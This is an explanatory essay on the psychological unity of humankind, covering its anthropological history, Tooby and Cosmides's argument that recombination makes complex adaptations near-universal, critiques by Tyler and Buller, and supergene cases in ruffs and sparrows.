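# The Psychological Unity of Humankind and the Limits of Human Models of Other Minds

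## What does the thesis claim, and where did it come from?

The psychological unity thesis is the claim that all humans share the same basic mental machinery and differ mainly in how that machinery is set and in what they have learned. Anthropologists have argued about it since the 1860s, mostly under the older name "the psychic unity of mankind". Around 1990, evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, restated it in biological terms.

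Biology at first seems to count against the thesis. Many genes exist in a population in several alternative versions, called alleles. In sexual reproduction, recombination reshuffles the parents' genes, so no two people except identical twins carry the same combination. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* that each person varies from the rest of the species in tens of thousands of ways. Yet an anthropologist living with an unfamiliar people expects to find jokes, promises and sexual jealousy, and does find them. It is not obvious how such different sets of genes could produce such similar minds.

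### Three readings

People who affirm the thesis have meant at least three things by it, and the three differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim, the equal-capacity claim, is that no human population lacks a basic mental capacity that others have. It applies to populations rather than individuals and leaves open where the capacities come from. Refuting it would require finding a people whose healthy children cannot learn, for example, to count or to master a grammar, even when they grow up among people who can. A language with very few number words would not refute it, since children learn their vocabulary from the people around them.

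The shared-design claim goes further. Every normally developed human, on this reading, has the same set of evolved mental mechanisms, with differing settings. A mechanism here is whatever takes in a certain kind of information and turns it into behaviour or a change of mind; the machinery that makes people flare up at an insult would be one. Two people can have very different tempers and still have the same machinery for losing them. What would sink the claim is the discovery of healthy people, alike in sex and age, whose minds do the same job with differently organised machinery, built by different sets of genes. (The qualification about sex and age is needed because Tooby and Cosmides themselves count males and females, and children and adults, as partly different designs.)

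Another claim, near-identity, is that human brains are so alike that the differences between people are minor. Large differences in settings would count against this claim even if everybody had the same mechanisms. But what counts as "minor" depends on the standard of comparison. Somebody choosing a spouse uses a different standard from somebody comparing humans with octopuses, and no finding can refute the claim until a defender of near-identity picks one.

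Near-identity more or less implies shared design, and shared design implies equal capacity, but neither implication holds in reverse, which is easy to forget when interpreting evidence. Tooby and Cosmides cite figures that put 85 percent of human genetic variation within groups, 8 percent between tribes or nations of the same "race", and 7 percent between "races". By these figures, the average genetic difference between a Swiss villager and a neighbour is about twelve times the difference between the average Swiss and the average Peruvian. This is good evidence for equal capacity because it leaves little room for populations of fundamentally different kinds, though the 7 percent could in principle include a gene that mattered. It is not evidence for near-identity, and if anything it counts against it, because most of the variation is between members of the same group.

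### From elementary ideas to "primitive mentality"

The German ethnographer Adolf Bastian (1826–1905) brought the thesis into anthropology. He went to sea as a ship's doctor in 1851, spent about twenty-five years of his life from then on travelling, and published the three-volume *Der Mensch in der Geschichte* (Man in History) in 1860. According to Baldus and Köpping's *Bastian, Adolf*, he held that all individuals share a fairly small number of "elementary ideas". Travellers meet only "folk ideas", the forms that a particular people has given to these shared ideas under the influence of its surroundings and history. The scholar has to allow for both influences to work back to the elementary idea, which Bastian compared to the chemist's element and the botanist's cell. Many peoples, for instance, place the land of the dead in the west, where the sun and stars disappear.

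Some of Bastian's contemporaries denied even that all humans had a common origin. The biologist Ernst Haeckel, one of his fiercest opponents, believed that the main human races descended from different anthropoid species.

The thesis's leading defender in Britain was Edward Tylor. In *The Science of Culture*, the first chapter of *Primitive Culture* (1871), he defined culture as a whole made up of knowledge, belief, custom and other things that people acquire as members of a society. He sorted societies into savage, barbarian and civilised, which he took to be stages that all societies pass through. He called differences of race comparatively superficial. In a passage that Quakers in the World's *Edward Burnett Tylor* reproduces, he attributed the sequence to "similar human nature acting through successively changed conditions". Eriksen and Nielsen (2001), in *A History of Anthropology*,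 point out that such a theory presupposes psychic unity. If races differed fundamentally in mind, a living "savage" would be no guide to the ancestors of Europeans.

So the thesis was compatible with ranking peoples. Eriksen and Nielsen write that all the leading anthropologists of the period considered inherited differences negligible. But Stocking's *Franz Boas and the Culture Concept in Historical Perspective* (1966) reports that evolutionist writers often tied their ranking of cultures to a ranking of races, and that the philosopher Herbert Spencer described the savage as impulsive and incapable of abstraction.

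Franz Boas, who had worked under Bastian in Berlin and later trained much of the first generation of American anthropologists, disputed the ranking. Spencer had relied on a traveller who found the Indians of Vancouver Island inattentive. Boas had done fieldwork with the same people, the Kwakiutl, and in an 1894 address he argued that they were inattentive because the traveller's questions seemed trifling to them. When a subject interested them, Boas often tired first, and they planned elaborate distributions of property without any aids to memory. Yet in the same address, as Stocking notes, Boas repeated as authoritative a neurologist's opinion that brain growth stops early in the "lower races", which the neurologist had apparently inferred from how adolescents did at school.

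Boas made a more systematic case in *The Mind of Primitive Man* (1901). He asked whether peoples differ in how their minds are organised or only in the experience their minds work on, and he examined abstraction, inhibition and choice. All languages have grammatical and numerical categories, which require abstraction. All peoples restrain their impulses by some kind of custom, and all have standards in art and ethics, however strange to an outsider. He concluded that all three functions "are common to the whole of humanity". He allowed that their degree of development might differ somewhat between peoples, but thought nobody could yet measure it. The traditional material that people's minds work with plainly did differ. A European who hears of an explosion assumes that some chemicals have the property of exploding, and someone who grew up believing that stones are alive fits the explosion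 into that belief, but neither has explained it.

Direct tests gave him some support, though not decisive support. At the 1904 St. Louis world's fair, the psychologist Robert Woodworth and a student examined about 1,100 people from many parts of the world. Woodworth concluded in 1910 that sensory and motor processes vary between individuals but are about the same across races. He also compared the two-ounce difference between the average brain weights of black and white people with the twenty-five-ounce range within each group. He said that no adequate test of intelligence existed.

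Boas criticized a bad argument for unity as well as the arguments against it. Some of Bastian's followers reasoned that if the same custom turns up independently all over the world, the human mind must obey the same laws everywhere. In *The Limitations of the Comparative Method of Anthropology* (1896), Boas replied that the same custom can have different causes. People wear masks to hide from a spirit of disease, to impersonate a spirit that will scare off others, to commemorate the dead, or to act out a myth. Counting the peoples who wear masks therefore can't show that a common mental law explains the custom. Boas made this objection even though he believed in equal mental capacity, and it applies to every later list of human universals.

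The best-known dissenter was the French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl. According to the encyclopedia entry *primitive mentality*, his doubts began when a colleague sent him a translation of ancient Chinese philosophers and he could not understand it. He did not believe, as Tylor would have, that people elsewhere have the same intellect and less information. In a book of 1910 he called primitive thought "pre-logical" and "mystical", and held that it follows a "law of participation", under which people treat things as sharing in one another through unseen forces and are not troubled by the contradictions. The label outraged many anthropologists. Late in life he seems to have withdrawn much of this, and his notebooks record that non-logical thinking is common in modern societies too, among gamblers for example. If mentalities vary with the society in which a person grows up, a child moved to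 another society would acquire its mentality, so his theory would not contradict the equal-capacity reading of the thesis.

### The evolutionary version

Anthropologists settled this argument in favor of psychic unity and then made little use of the idea. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Psychic unity of mankind* describes it as generally accepted but no longer of much use in building theories. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) blamed the way social scientists had reasoned. Social scientists had held that infants are the same everywhere, that adults differ profoundly, and that a constant cannot explain a variable. They had concluded that the evolved mind explains little about adult thought and that culture explains nearly all of it. Someone who reasons this way can fully accept the equal-capacity claim while denying that people share any rich mental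 design. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote, wrote that "humanity is as various in its essence as in its expression" without meaning that infants differ.

Tooby and Cosmides admit that they are compressing hundreds of separate positions into one, and Geertz dismissed the blank slate as a view that no serious person holds. But inferring that a constant cannot explain a variable looks like a mistake, whoever made it. A female ant grows into a worker or a queen depending on her diet. The same developmental programme produces both of these very different outcomes, and it also limits the effect of diet, which cannot turn her into another species.

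Tooby and Cosmides distinguish innate psychology from manifest psychology. Innate psychology is the set of mental mechanisms and the developmental programmes that build them. A trait can be innate in this sense without being present at birth; beards are an example. Manifest psychology is what those mechanisms produce in given circumstances, such as a person's actual beliefs, habits, fears and traits. The thesis in its shared-design form is only about innate psychology, and it allows manifest psychologies to differ to any degree. A defender could therefore dismiss every awkward difference as manifest, so that no difference would count against the thesis. To prevent this, Tooby and Cosmides propose testing the link between circumstance and outcome by naming the mechanism, specifying which inputs it responds to, and checking whether its different outputs suit the different inputs as a well-designed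 mechanism's would.

They expect the innate level to be uniform because of how complex adaptations are inherited. A complex adaptation, such as the eye, is a trait that natural selection has built from many interdependent parts, which require many genes. If the necessary genes varied from person to person, recombination would keep breaking up the set, so such traits ought to be nearly universal. Genetic differences between people would then appear mostly as differences of degree.

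Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population, that goes with genetic differences. It is often mistaken for a measure of how far the trait depends on genes. Genes specify legs, but the heritability of having two legs is zero, because virtually everyone is born with two and there is no variation to explain. Tooby and Cosmides apply the same reasoning to temper. If all humans have one complex mechanism that regulates aggression, and genetic differences make it easier to trigger in some people than in others, then having a "shorter fuse" is heritable but the mechanism itself is not. Finding that temper is heritable is therefore not evidence for or against a shared design.

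In 1991 the anthropologist Donald Brown published a list of human universals, made up of more than a hundred manifest traits that ethnographers find in every culture they study. Many are so ordinary that few people report them. People everywhere have a sense of humour, tell stories, hold marriage rituals, make promises, keep secrets and become sexually jealous. The list is impressive, but Boas's masks are a reason to be careful with it. A universal custom may have several causes, or may arise because people everywhere face the same problems. Universal traits are not always adaptations either. For example, all bones are white, but not because selection favoured the colour.

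Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, combined Brown's list with the evolutionary argument in a 2008 essay for a wide audience, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. The essay describes genetic variation as a thin froth above a deep pool of universality. Most of it argues for shared design, with an exception for some differences between the sexes, but it ends by stating that humans "must all be very nearly clones". The argument about complex adaptations does not establish that near-identity, because it does not address how much the remaining variation matters. One of the first readers to comment made roughly this point, that people may be almost identical compared with the range of all possible minds and still vary enormously from a human point of view.

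Yudkowsky used the thesis to argue that if humans know only one kind of mind from the inside, their expectations about any other kind, animal or artificial, are suspect. People do not ask whether a new acquaintance is capable of joy, just as they do not check a room for oxygen before they walk in. The assumption works with other humans, and on the shared-design claim it works because they have the same machinery. If so, a lifetime of success with it is evidence only about minds built to that design. With other kinds of mind, people may attribute joy, anger or resentment because of their own machinery, without noticing that they have assumed anything. Besides human unity, the inference requires that people use their own minds as the model for others and correct too little for the differences, and that the other minds differ in the respects that matter.

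## Why would sexual reproduction give every human the same mental machinery?

Tooby and Cosmides set out three premises in 1990 for the claim that complex mental mechanisms must be nearly universal: mental mechanisms are complex, complex mechanisms take many genes to build, and sexual reproduction reshuffles those genes in every generation.

### From complexity to universality

Mental mechanisms are complex, as becomes obvious when somebody tries to write down a procedure for seeing a cup or recognising a cousin. The complexity is easy to miss because people do these things without effort. It is harder to establish how many genes it takes to build such a mechanism, and Tooby and Cosmides argue by analogy with the body. Even bacteria coordinate sets of more than fifty genes, and the human female reproductive system, with its uterus, hormone receptors and milk glands, takes thousands. Nobody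 has counted the genes behind sexual jealousy, so the premise that there are many is an extrapolation, though a fairly safe one.

The parts that genes build also have to fit together. A slight change to one part of a car engine may make it run slightly better or worse, but replacing that part with one of a radically different design stops the engine. An engineer can make the new part work by also redesigning the parts around it. Mutation is random and almost never changes several parts in a coordinated way, so natural selection is mostly limited to small changes to a design that already works.

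Sexual reproduction makes it hard to pass on a complex adaptation intact, because each child receives only a random half of each parent's genes. Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* illustrates this with an adaptation that needs six interdependent genes, each present independently in 10 percent of people. Only 0.1⁶ of people, or one in a million, would have all six.

Any one of the six genes is then nearly useless, because it helps its carrier only when the other five are also present, which happens in one carrier out of 100,000 (0.1⁵). If the complete adaptation lets people raise 5 percent more children, the average carrier of a single gene gains 5 percent divided by 100,000, or 0.00005 percent. Chance has a larger effect, since carriers vary in how many children they have for reasons unconnected with the gene. A common rule of thumb in population genetics is that chance outweighs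 selection when a gene's advantage is smaller than 1/(2N), where N is the number of individuals who breed. When N is ten thousand, this threshold is 0.005 percent, a hundred times the gene's advantage.

(These sums treat each person as having one copy of each gene. People actually have two, one from each parent, and that helps a little. If 10 percent of the copies are the useful version and a single copy is enough, 19 percent of people have it, and about one person in 21,000 has the full set. The advantage of each gene rises to roughly 0.001 percent, which is still below the threshold.)

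The result depends heavily on the number of genes. The table below uses the same 5 percent benefit, population of ten thousand and single copy per person, and assumes that an incomplete set of genes gives no benefit.

| Genes needed | How common each must be before selection outweighs luck | People with the full set if each gene is at 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 6 | 25% | 94% |
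| 20 | 70% | 82% |
| 100 | 93% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.004% |

An organ that needed a hundred genes would be missing from almost two-thirds of the population even if 99 percent of people carried each one. Nearly everyone has a pancreas, so the genes it can't do without must be more common than that. Real organs tolerate some faulty parts, so fewer people would lack the organ than this calculation suggests, but the more genes an organ needs, the more common each must be. The argument has almost no force against differences that rest on a single gene. Tooby and Cosmides accept that these can be adaptive, and give the example of adults who can digest milk sugar, an ability that selection favoured in milk-drinking cultures.

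Complex adaptations evolve one gene at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful alone. Once A is common, gene B, which works only with A, becomes useful, and then perhaps C and D. Each addition makes the earlier genes harder to replace, because a version of A that would work better alone may spoil B, C or D. Yudkowsky notes that some human genes that control embryonic development still have recognisable counterparts in fruit flies.

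### Why the genes don't stay together

Recombination prevents a population from staying divided into families that carry all six genes, and so have the adaptation, and families that carry none. It is easy to calculate how quickly recombination would break down such a division.

Suppose that 10 percent of a population carries both of two genes, A and B, and the other 90 percent carries neither. If the genes were distributed independently, only 1 percent of people would have both. The excess over chance, which geneticists write as D, is therefore 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 at the start. With random mating and no selection, it shrinks by the formula

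D(t) = D(0)(1 − r)^t

where t is the number of generations and r is the chance that recombination separates the two genes in any one generation. For genes on different chromosomes r is 0.5, so D halves every generation. After five generations 1.3 percent of people carry both genes, and after ten the figure is barely above the 1 percent that chance would produce.

Associations between genes that lie close together on one chromosome last longer. At a recombination rate (r) of 0.01, the association takes about 69 generations to halve. When r is 0 it never decays, and a whole set of genes can pass down as a unit. Such units, called supergenes, exist in some species, although in 1990 Tooby and Cosmides knew of no evidence for one with a hundred functional genes in humans. Selection can also slow the decay by favouring people who have the complete set, but for unlinked genes it would have to restore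 half of the association every generation. Barriers to marriage between groups would slow the decay too, so Tooby and Cosmides add in their 1992 chapter that the argument applies especially to long-lived species with open populations, such as humans.

### Two designs from one set of genes

The argument seems to rule out the different bodily designs of women and men. Tooby and Cosmides answer that both sexes carry the genes for both designs. Except for genes on the Y chromosome, every gene a person carries has been in both women and men in earlier generations. A man carries the genes for building a uterus and passes them on to his daughters. Women and men are two morphs, meaning distinct and internally coordinated types within one species, and they differ because of which genetic programmes run in each.

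In humans a genetic switch selects the male or female programme of development. Tooby and Cosmides identified the switch as the gene for a protein called the H-Y antigen, while the philosopher David Buller, in *Evolutionary Psychology*, names the SRY gene. Both place it on the Y chromosome and agree that it only triggers male development, the instructions for which are in hundreds or thousands of other genes. Recombination can't break up this kind of switch, because it is a single gene and everyone has everything it depends on.

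In some other species, such as alligators and silverside fish, sex usually depends on an environmental cue, the temperature during incubation. A cue lets the animal suit its development to the conditions it meets, whereas a genetic switch commits it at conception. Tooby and Cosmides therefore expect switches mainly where development has to begin before the environment offers reliable information, as with sex in mammals, or where no reliable cue exists. They expect personality to depend on cues. They suggest that a child whose family is violent has probably been born into a violent society, and that a mechanism that responded by lowering the threshold for aggression would prepare the child for it. They cite evidence that abused children are disproportionately aggressive as adults. The evidence fits, but violent parents also pass on their genes, so it doesn't show that such a mechanism exists.

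Yudkowsky also argues that if one version of a switch gene led to a better design, that version would spread until everybody had it, leaving the species with one design again. Two designs can last only if neither outcompetes the other, as with the sexes, which need each other to reproduce.

It is harder to show that personality types, such as introverts and extraverts, are morphs. A researcher would have to find a range of traits that vary together, show that the combination makes adaptive sense, and show that each type does better when it is rare. In 1990, Tooby and Cosmides knew of no personality trait that had passed all three tests. This was weak support for their view, because researchers had hardly looked for such evidence.

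### Inherited but not heritable

If the argument is right, the genes that matter most for building a mind should contribute least to the differences between minds. Having two legs has low heritability for the same reason. While a helpful gene is spreading, the variation it contributes to a trait is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of gene copies in the population that are the helpful version. That product is 0.09 when p is 10 percent, 0.25 at 50 percent, about 0.01 at 99 percent, and zero once everybody has the gene. A geneticist who measured the trait halfway through the gene's spread might call it highly heritable, while one who measured it at the end would find no heritability, even though the gene's effect on each person who carried it had not changed.

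Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, likewise writes that consistent selection for a trait usually drives its heritability to zero. Selection needs heritable variation to start with but uses it up, so it is a mistake to demand that evolutionary psychologists prove a trait heritable before they call it an adaptation.

A trait can be heritable even if the mechanism that produces it is the same in everyone. Suppose that everyone is aggressive when aggression is likely to work. It works better for strong people, and strength is partly heritable, so aggressiveness will be partly heritable too. Tooby and Cosmides call this reactive heritability. In support they cite a 1956 study by Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, in which 60 percent of juvenile delinquents had a muscular build and fewer than 5 percent a slight one. The numbers would look the same if a hormone such as testosterone both built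 muscle and lowered the threshold for violence. Tooby and Cosmides discuss this kind of explanation a few pages later.

Selection uses up variation, so the large amount that remains in human genes needs an explanation. Tooby and Cosmides attribute most of it to parasites. A disease-causing microbe may go through nearly a million generations in one host's lifetime, which gives it time to adapt to that host's proteins. It can then infect anyone with the same proteins. Sexual reproduction gives children a new combination of proteins, so the microbe has to adapt again.

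Organisms therefore have conflicting needs for parts that work together predictably and for materials that differ from their neighbours'. Tooby and Cosmides compare the outcome to three houses with the same layout, built of wood, brick and stone. The houses are the same to the people who live in them, but termites that can eat the wooden one can't eat the other two.

A nervous system made of slightly different proteins will work slightly differently, so Tooby and Cosmides expect heritable differences in nearly everything that psychologists can measure, including tastes, reflexes, memory and activity level. They compare the effect to giving initially identical people ten thousand microscopic lesions each, at random places in the brain. But they expect these differences to be quantitative, and even one that looks all-or-nothing may be a difference of degree. For example, if two people have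 the same experiences and only one develops a phobia of snakes, perhaps the same mechanism has a lower threshold in that person. The recombination argument does not depend on the parasite theory, which explains only why the materials vary.

### Does gene A have to be universal first?

Yudkowsky stated the strongest form of the conclusion, that complex adaptations in a sexually reproducing species are "necessarily universal". He reasoned that if gene B depends on gene A, A must become nearly universal before selection substantially favours B. Tim Tyler, who writes essays on ageing and artificial intelligence, objected in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay that B can spread when only 20 percent of the population has A, provided that B does not harm people without A.

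The arithmetic supports him. Let b be the benefit of B to somebody who has A, f the share of people who have A, and c the average cost of carrying B. The net advantage of B is

b × f − c

If B gives a 5 percent benefit to people who have A, 20 percent of people have A, and B carries no penalty, then B has an average advantage of 1 percent. That is a fifth of what it would be if everybody had A, but it is still two hundred times the threshold below which luck outweighs selection in a population of ten thousand. A penalty of half a percent for every carrier would slow B's spread without stopping it. A penalty of 1 percent would cancel the advantage, and 2 percent would make B die out. So the premise about A is false as a general rule, and it is far from true when B carries little or no penalty.

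The conclusion is better supported than the premise. As B spreads, A becomes more valuable, because more of the people who carry A also carry B. Unless something holds A back, nearly everyone ends up with both genes. Some genes do better when they are rare, which could hold A back. Tyler gives blood types as an example of genes that persist in this way. But even if A stays at 20 percent forever, a gene B with no harmful effects keeps its 1 percent advantage and spreads until everyone has it. So does a gene C that improves on A and B together. Eventually everyone carries B, C and the rest, but only the fifth of the population that carries A has the working adaptation, so A acts as a genetic switch.

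In that case, there is a complex adaptation that most people lack, which Yudkowsky says can't happen except between the sexes. Yet nearly all the genes for it are universal, as Tooby and Cosmides say they must be. Tyler's point doesn't make a complex adaptation possible if all its genes stay uncommon. If a gene depends on four others and each of those is at 20 percent, its advantage is 5 percent × 0.2⁴, or 0.008 percent, and a disadvantage of one hundredth of a percent outweighs that. If it depends on five, the advantage is below the threshold even when the gene has no disadvantage.

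### Buller's doubts

Buller disputes Tooby and Cosmides's picture of the mind as well as the genetics. Their school of evolutionary psychology holds that the mind contains hundreds or thousands of modules, specialised mechanisms that each evolved to solve one kind of problem. One of their arguments is that a woman who chose a mate with the mechanism she used for choosing food would choose a very strange mate. Buller replies that one mechanism can produce different behaviour in different situations. For example, a girl who learns by copying others will pick plump and juicy peaches as her parents do, but will choose a partner the way other women choose theirs. He thinks the brain starts with a few biases in what it attends to, and that experience shapes the specialised circuits later.

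Buller may well be right about peaches and partners, but the recombination argument applies to any mechanism that takes many genes to build, whether or not it is a module. A general ability to learn by watching others would surely take many genes, as would a brain that can wire itself in response to experience, so both would have to be as close to universal as any module. On Buller's account, though, experience shapes the specialised circuits, and if so, adults will have similar circuits only to the extent that they grow up in similar conditions. Frank Miele, replying to Buller in *Skeptic*, points out that evolutionary psychologists disagree among themselves about modules, and that several accept general abilities such as working memory alongside the specialised ones.

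Buller challenges the genetic argument from recombination itself with the example of *P. sculpta*, a small marine isopod crustacean whose males come in three sizes. Large males guard harems inside sponges, and small males sneak past them. Medium-sized males resemble females and get in by imitating female courtship. All three types have equal reproductive success, and biologists have identified the genes responsible for the differences between them. Buller concludes that the argument must be mistaken, since it implies that such animals could not exist.

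Whether the isopods refute Tooby and Cosmides depends on how many genes differ between the three kinds of male, which Buller doesn't say. If each kind has its own large set of genes, the isopods do refute them, because their argument predicts that recombination would have broken up those sets. If one gene with three versions selects among programmes that all the isopods carry, it is a genetic switch, which Tooby and Cosmides allow for. Such a switch should last when the three kinds of male are equally successful, as they are here.

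Buller's argument from the human sexes is stronger. Male and female designs can differ by a single gene, SRY, so other single genes could in principle produce other differences in design among people of the same sex. Tooby and Cosmides concede that they can't rule this out, but they think it is rare because environmental cues are usually a better way to switch between designs. That is a judgement about what selection would favour, and it is much less secure than the arithmetic of recombination.

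Defenders of psychological unity usually respond to evidence of heritable differences by saying that a mechanism's parameters may vary while its design does not, much as people's stomachs differ in size and acidity but share the same basic design. Buller objects that selection also acts on quantitative differences, which can grow into differences of design. The sexes began this way, when selection favoured large sex cells, which could store nutrients, and small ones, which could move, over those in between.

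The example shows that the line between a setting and a design is not fixed. It is less damaging to the idea of a shared genetic design than it looks, because the process ended in two programmes that both sexes carry. A different weakness of the reply about parameters is that it sets no limit on the size of the differences. A commenter under *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* made this objection about pity. If everyone has the mechanism but its strength can be anything from zero upwards, the commenter wrote, then we can't predict how much pity anyone will feel from knowing that people share it. The objection is fair against the near-identity claim but less so against the shared-design claim, which predicts that the same kinds of circumstance should arouse pity in different people, even if far more strongly in some than in others.

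Tooby and Cosmides also appeal to anatomy. Any page of *Gray's Anatomy*, the standard medical textbook, describes people from all over the world, and they expect a description of the mind to apply just as widely. Buller answers that uniformity on a coarse scale doesn't imply uniformity on a fine one. All primates have two eyes and a stomach, so we can learn little from them about recently evolved human mechanisms that may occupy small parts of the brain. The textbook is therefore good evidence that recombination enforces a common body plan, but much weaker evidence that all humans share the same mechanism for jealousy.

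"Necessarily universal" is therefore too strong. Tooby and Cosmides were more careful in 1992, when they wrote that selection "usually tends to make complex adaptations universal or nearly universal", and the arithmetic supports about that much. "Nearly" is needed because mutations keep breaking genes, and a single broken gene can sometimes disable a whole mechanism. "Usually" is needed because of switches. If a switch gave some women a differently organised mechanism for jealousy from others, all of them would still carry the genes for both versions, so recombination would not remove the difference. The shared-design claim would still be false of jealousy, because it is about the mechanisms people actually have.

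## How far can genes still make human minds differ?

Supergenes, the blocks of genes that recombination can't separate, are the main exception to the recombination argument. Tooby and Cosmides dismissed them in a footnote, writing that linkage among 20, 50, 100 or 1,000 genes that work together is "simply not observed—and not expected". Biologists have since documented it in butterflies, ants and birds. One of the best-studied cases is the ruff, a wading bird.

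### A hundred genes that travel together

Male ruffs compete for females on shared display grounds. Between 80 and 95 percent of them are "independents", which mostly have dark neck feathers and fight one another for small territories. Another 5 to 20 percent are "satellites", which have pale feathers and hold no territory. A satellite displays beside an independent and mates when the independent is distracted. Fewer than 1 percent are "faeders", small males that look like females and mate by stealth. A male belongs to one type for life, and the types differ in size, plumage, aggression and courtship.

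In satellites and faeders, a stretch of about 4.5 million DNA letters on one chromosome is reversed. *Gene Expression Modification by an Autosomal Inversion* (Loveland, Lank and Küpper, 2021) puts at most 125 genes in this inversion, and *Low Mutation Load in a Supergene Underpinning Alternative Male Mating Strategies* (Hill, Enbody and colleagues, 2023) counts 107. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, the two chromosomes of each pair line up and swap matching pieces. An inverted stretch doesn't line up properly with a normal one, and a swap inside it usually leaves some genes missing and others doubled, so the offspring die. The gene versions inside the inversion are therefore passed down as one block.

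All ruffs have the same genes in this stretch, but the inverted form may have had 3.8 million years to accumulate its own versions of them. One end of the inversion cuts through a gene that cells need to divide. Birds with two inverted copies don't survive, so every satellite and faeder has one inverted copy and one normal one. Faeders carry the original inversion. The satellite form arose later, through a rare exchange of pieces between an inverted chromosome and a normal one. Hill and colleagues date that exchange to about 70,000 years ago, while earlier estimates put it at half a million years ago.

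*Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene* reports that captive females who carry the faeder block lay less often than independent females, lay smaller eggs and lose more of their young. With this disadvantage, the block should disappear unless faeder males have more offspring than the average male, so the paper infers that they do.

It isn't clear how many of the hundred genes matter. Loveland, Zemella and colleagues (2025), in *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs*, traced the hormonal difference between the types to one of them. Independents have a lot of testosterone in their blood, while satellites and faeders have little testosterone but more androstenedione, a weaker hormone. The gene codes for an enzyme that converts testosterone into androstenedione. It is far more active in the blood of satellites and faeders, and in laboratory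 tests the faeder enzyme was more than three times as efficient as the independent one. The testes of satellites and faeders contain seven or eight times as much testosterone as those of independents, but little of it circulates.

This looks much like the genetic switch that Tooby and Cosmides allowed for. Probably all male ruffs have the machinery for fighting, and low testosterone suppresses it in some. But testosterone can't explain every difference, because satellites and faeders have similar levels of it, yet only satellites grow ornamental feathers and court females. Other genes in the block presumably account for that difference.

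The white-throated sparrow has a much larger supergene. *Avian supergenes* (Taylor and Campagna, 2016) describes a block of more than 1,000 genes, roughly a tenth of the bird's genome. Sparrows with the block have white stripes, behave more aggressively and put less effort into their young than the tan-striped birds without it. White-striped birds nearly always mate with tan-striped ones, which keeps both types in the population.

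So Tooby and Cosmides were wrong to say that sets of differing genes cannot "in principle" code for alternative strategies in sexual species, but it is still true, as they observed, that nobody knows of such a case in humans. For a supergene to evolve, a stretch of chromosome must flip in a suitable place, and the result must bring an advantage that outweighs its harms. It may also need genes from another species. The sparrow's block, and perhaps the ruff's, may have come from an extinct relative through interbreeding. A separate species can build up a matched set of genes because the set isn't mixed with its rival every generation. Humans interbred with Neanderthals, so they could in principle have acquired a supergene this way too.

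Humans have large inversions too. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, found signs of recent natural selection at two of them, 8p23.1 on chromosome 8 and 17q21.31 on chromosome 17. Such a signal means that some variant in the region helped its carriers leave descendants. It doesn't identify the trait or show that there are two kinds of mind. To show that, researchers would have to find that people with one form of the inversion share a coordinated set of psychological traits that other people lack. An inversion with a large effect on personality should be fairly easy to find, since its carriers share a long stretch of distinctive DNA, but geneticists studying psychological traits find a very large number of variants with tiny effects.

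Those tiny effects might still produce distinct types. Flanagan and Alonzo (2024), in *Supergenes are not necessary to explain the maintenance of complex alternative phenotypes*, simulated a species in which some males court and others sneak matings, and some care for young and others don't. Between 8 and 64 genes influenced each trait. Each gene added or subtracted a little, and a male courted if his total passed a threshold. The types persisted about as well when the genes were scattered across the chromosomes as when they were grouped in a supergene. Recombination does little damage here because each trait depends on the sum of its genes' effects rather than on whether particular genes match.

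However, the simulation includes the ability to court from the start. It shows that many scattered genes can together switch between two programmes, but not whether they could build two different programmes from scratch. In humans, such a switch seems a likelier source of hidden types than a supergene, because it doesn't depend on a lucky accident to a chromosome.

### Why selection hasn't used up the variation

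Tooby and Cosmides thought that most heritable psychological variation was a neutral side effect of the struggle with parasites, and that much of the rest was damage from mutation. There are four main explanations for why this variation persists, and different ones can apply to different traits, or even to different genes behind the same trait.

The simplest explanation is neutrality, meaning that the differences don't affect how many descendants people leave. Penke, Denissen and Miller (2007), in *The evolutionary genetics of personality*, call it "largely irrelevant" to personality. Selection outweighs chance in a breeding population of ten thousand once an advantage exceeds 0.005 percent, or one extra child in 20,000. Anxiety and sociability probably have a larger effect than that on who marries, fights or falls ill.

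But selection can affect a trait while hardly affecting the individual genetic variants behind it. Suppose that people one standard deviation higher on some trait have 1 percent more children, and that a single variant raises the trait by a hundredth of a standard deviation. The variant's advantage is then 0.01 percent, only twice the threshold. Chance will strongly affect what happens to it, and a trait influenced by thousands of such variants will stay heritable for a very long time.

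Mutation–selection balance explains heritable differences as damage that selection hasn't yet removed. New harmful mutations keep arising, and selection keeps eliminating them, until the two rates match. For a variant that does harm in a single copy, the frequency at which this happens is about

q = u / s

where u is the rate at which new copies arise per generation and s is the share of offspring that a carrier loses. If u is one in 100,000 and s is 1 percent, q is 0.1 percent. That is rare, but if a thousand genes affect a trait in this way, the average person carries two harmful variants. About one person in seven carries none and about one in seven carries four or more, so people differ heritably even though selection opposes every one of the variants.

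In *An evolutionary framework for mental disorders*, Keller and Miller (2006) used this explanation for disorders such as schizophrenia, which are common and heritable although they do harm. Mayo and Leach (2006), in *Are common, harmful, heritable mental disorders common relative to other such non-mental disorders*, accepted it but doubted that there was a paradox to solve. Penke and colleagues favour it for intelligence, arguing that the brain depends on so many genes that it is a large target for mutation. The explanation's weakness is that it predicts rare variants, while many of the variants associated with psychological traits are common. Under q = u/s, a variant can be common only if it does almost no harm.

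Common variants fit better with incomplete sweeps, in which a useful variant is still spreading and some people don't have it yet. Tooby and Cosmides thought such variants made up only a small fraction of human variation. When Keller and Miller replied to their critics, they expanded their framework to include recent sweeps and arms races between species, in which each species must keep adapting to the other.

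Balancing selection keeps several genetic variants in a population because different variants do best in different circumstances, or because each does better when it is rare, as probably happens with the ruff's three types. Penke and colleagues apply this idea to personality. They treat a personality trait as a person's inherited pattern of responses to various environments, and suppose that different patterns succeed in different social niches. For example, a bold person may do well among strangers and badly in a feud. The biologist David Sloan Wilson had already argued against Tooby and Cosmides in 1994 that selection could keep genetically different behavioural strategies within a population. Tooby and Cosmides had themselves conceded that it would be surprising if no such cases existed.

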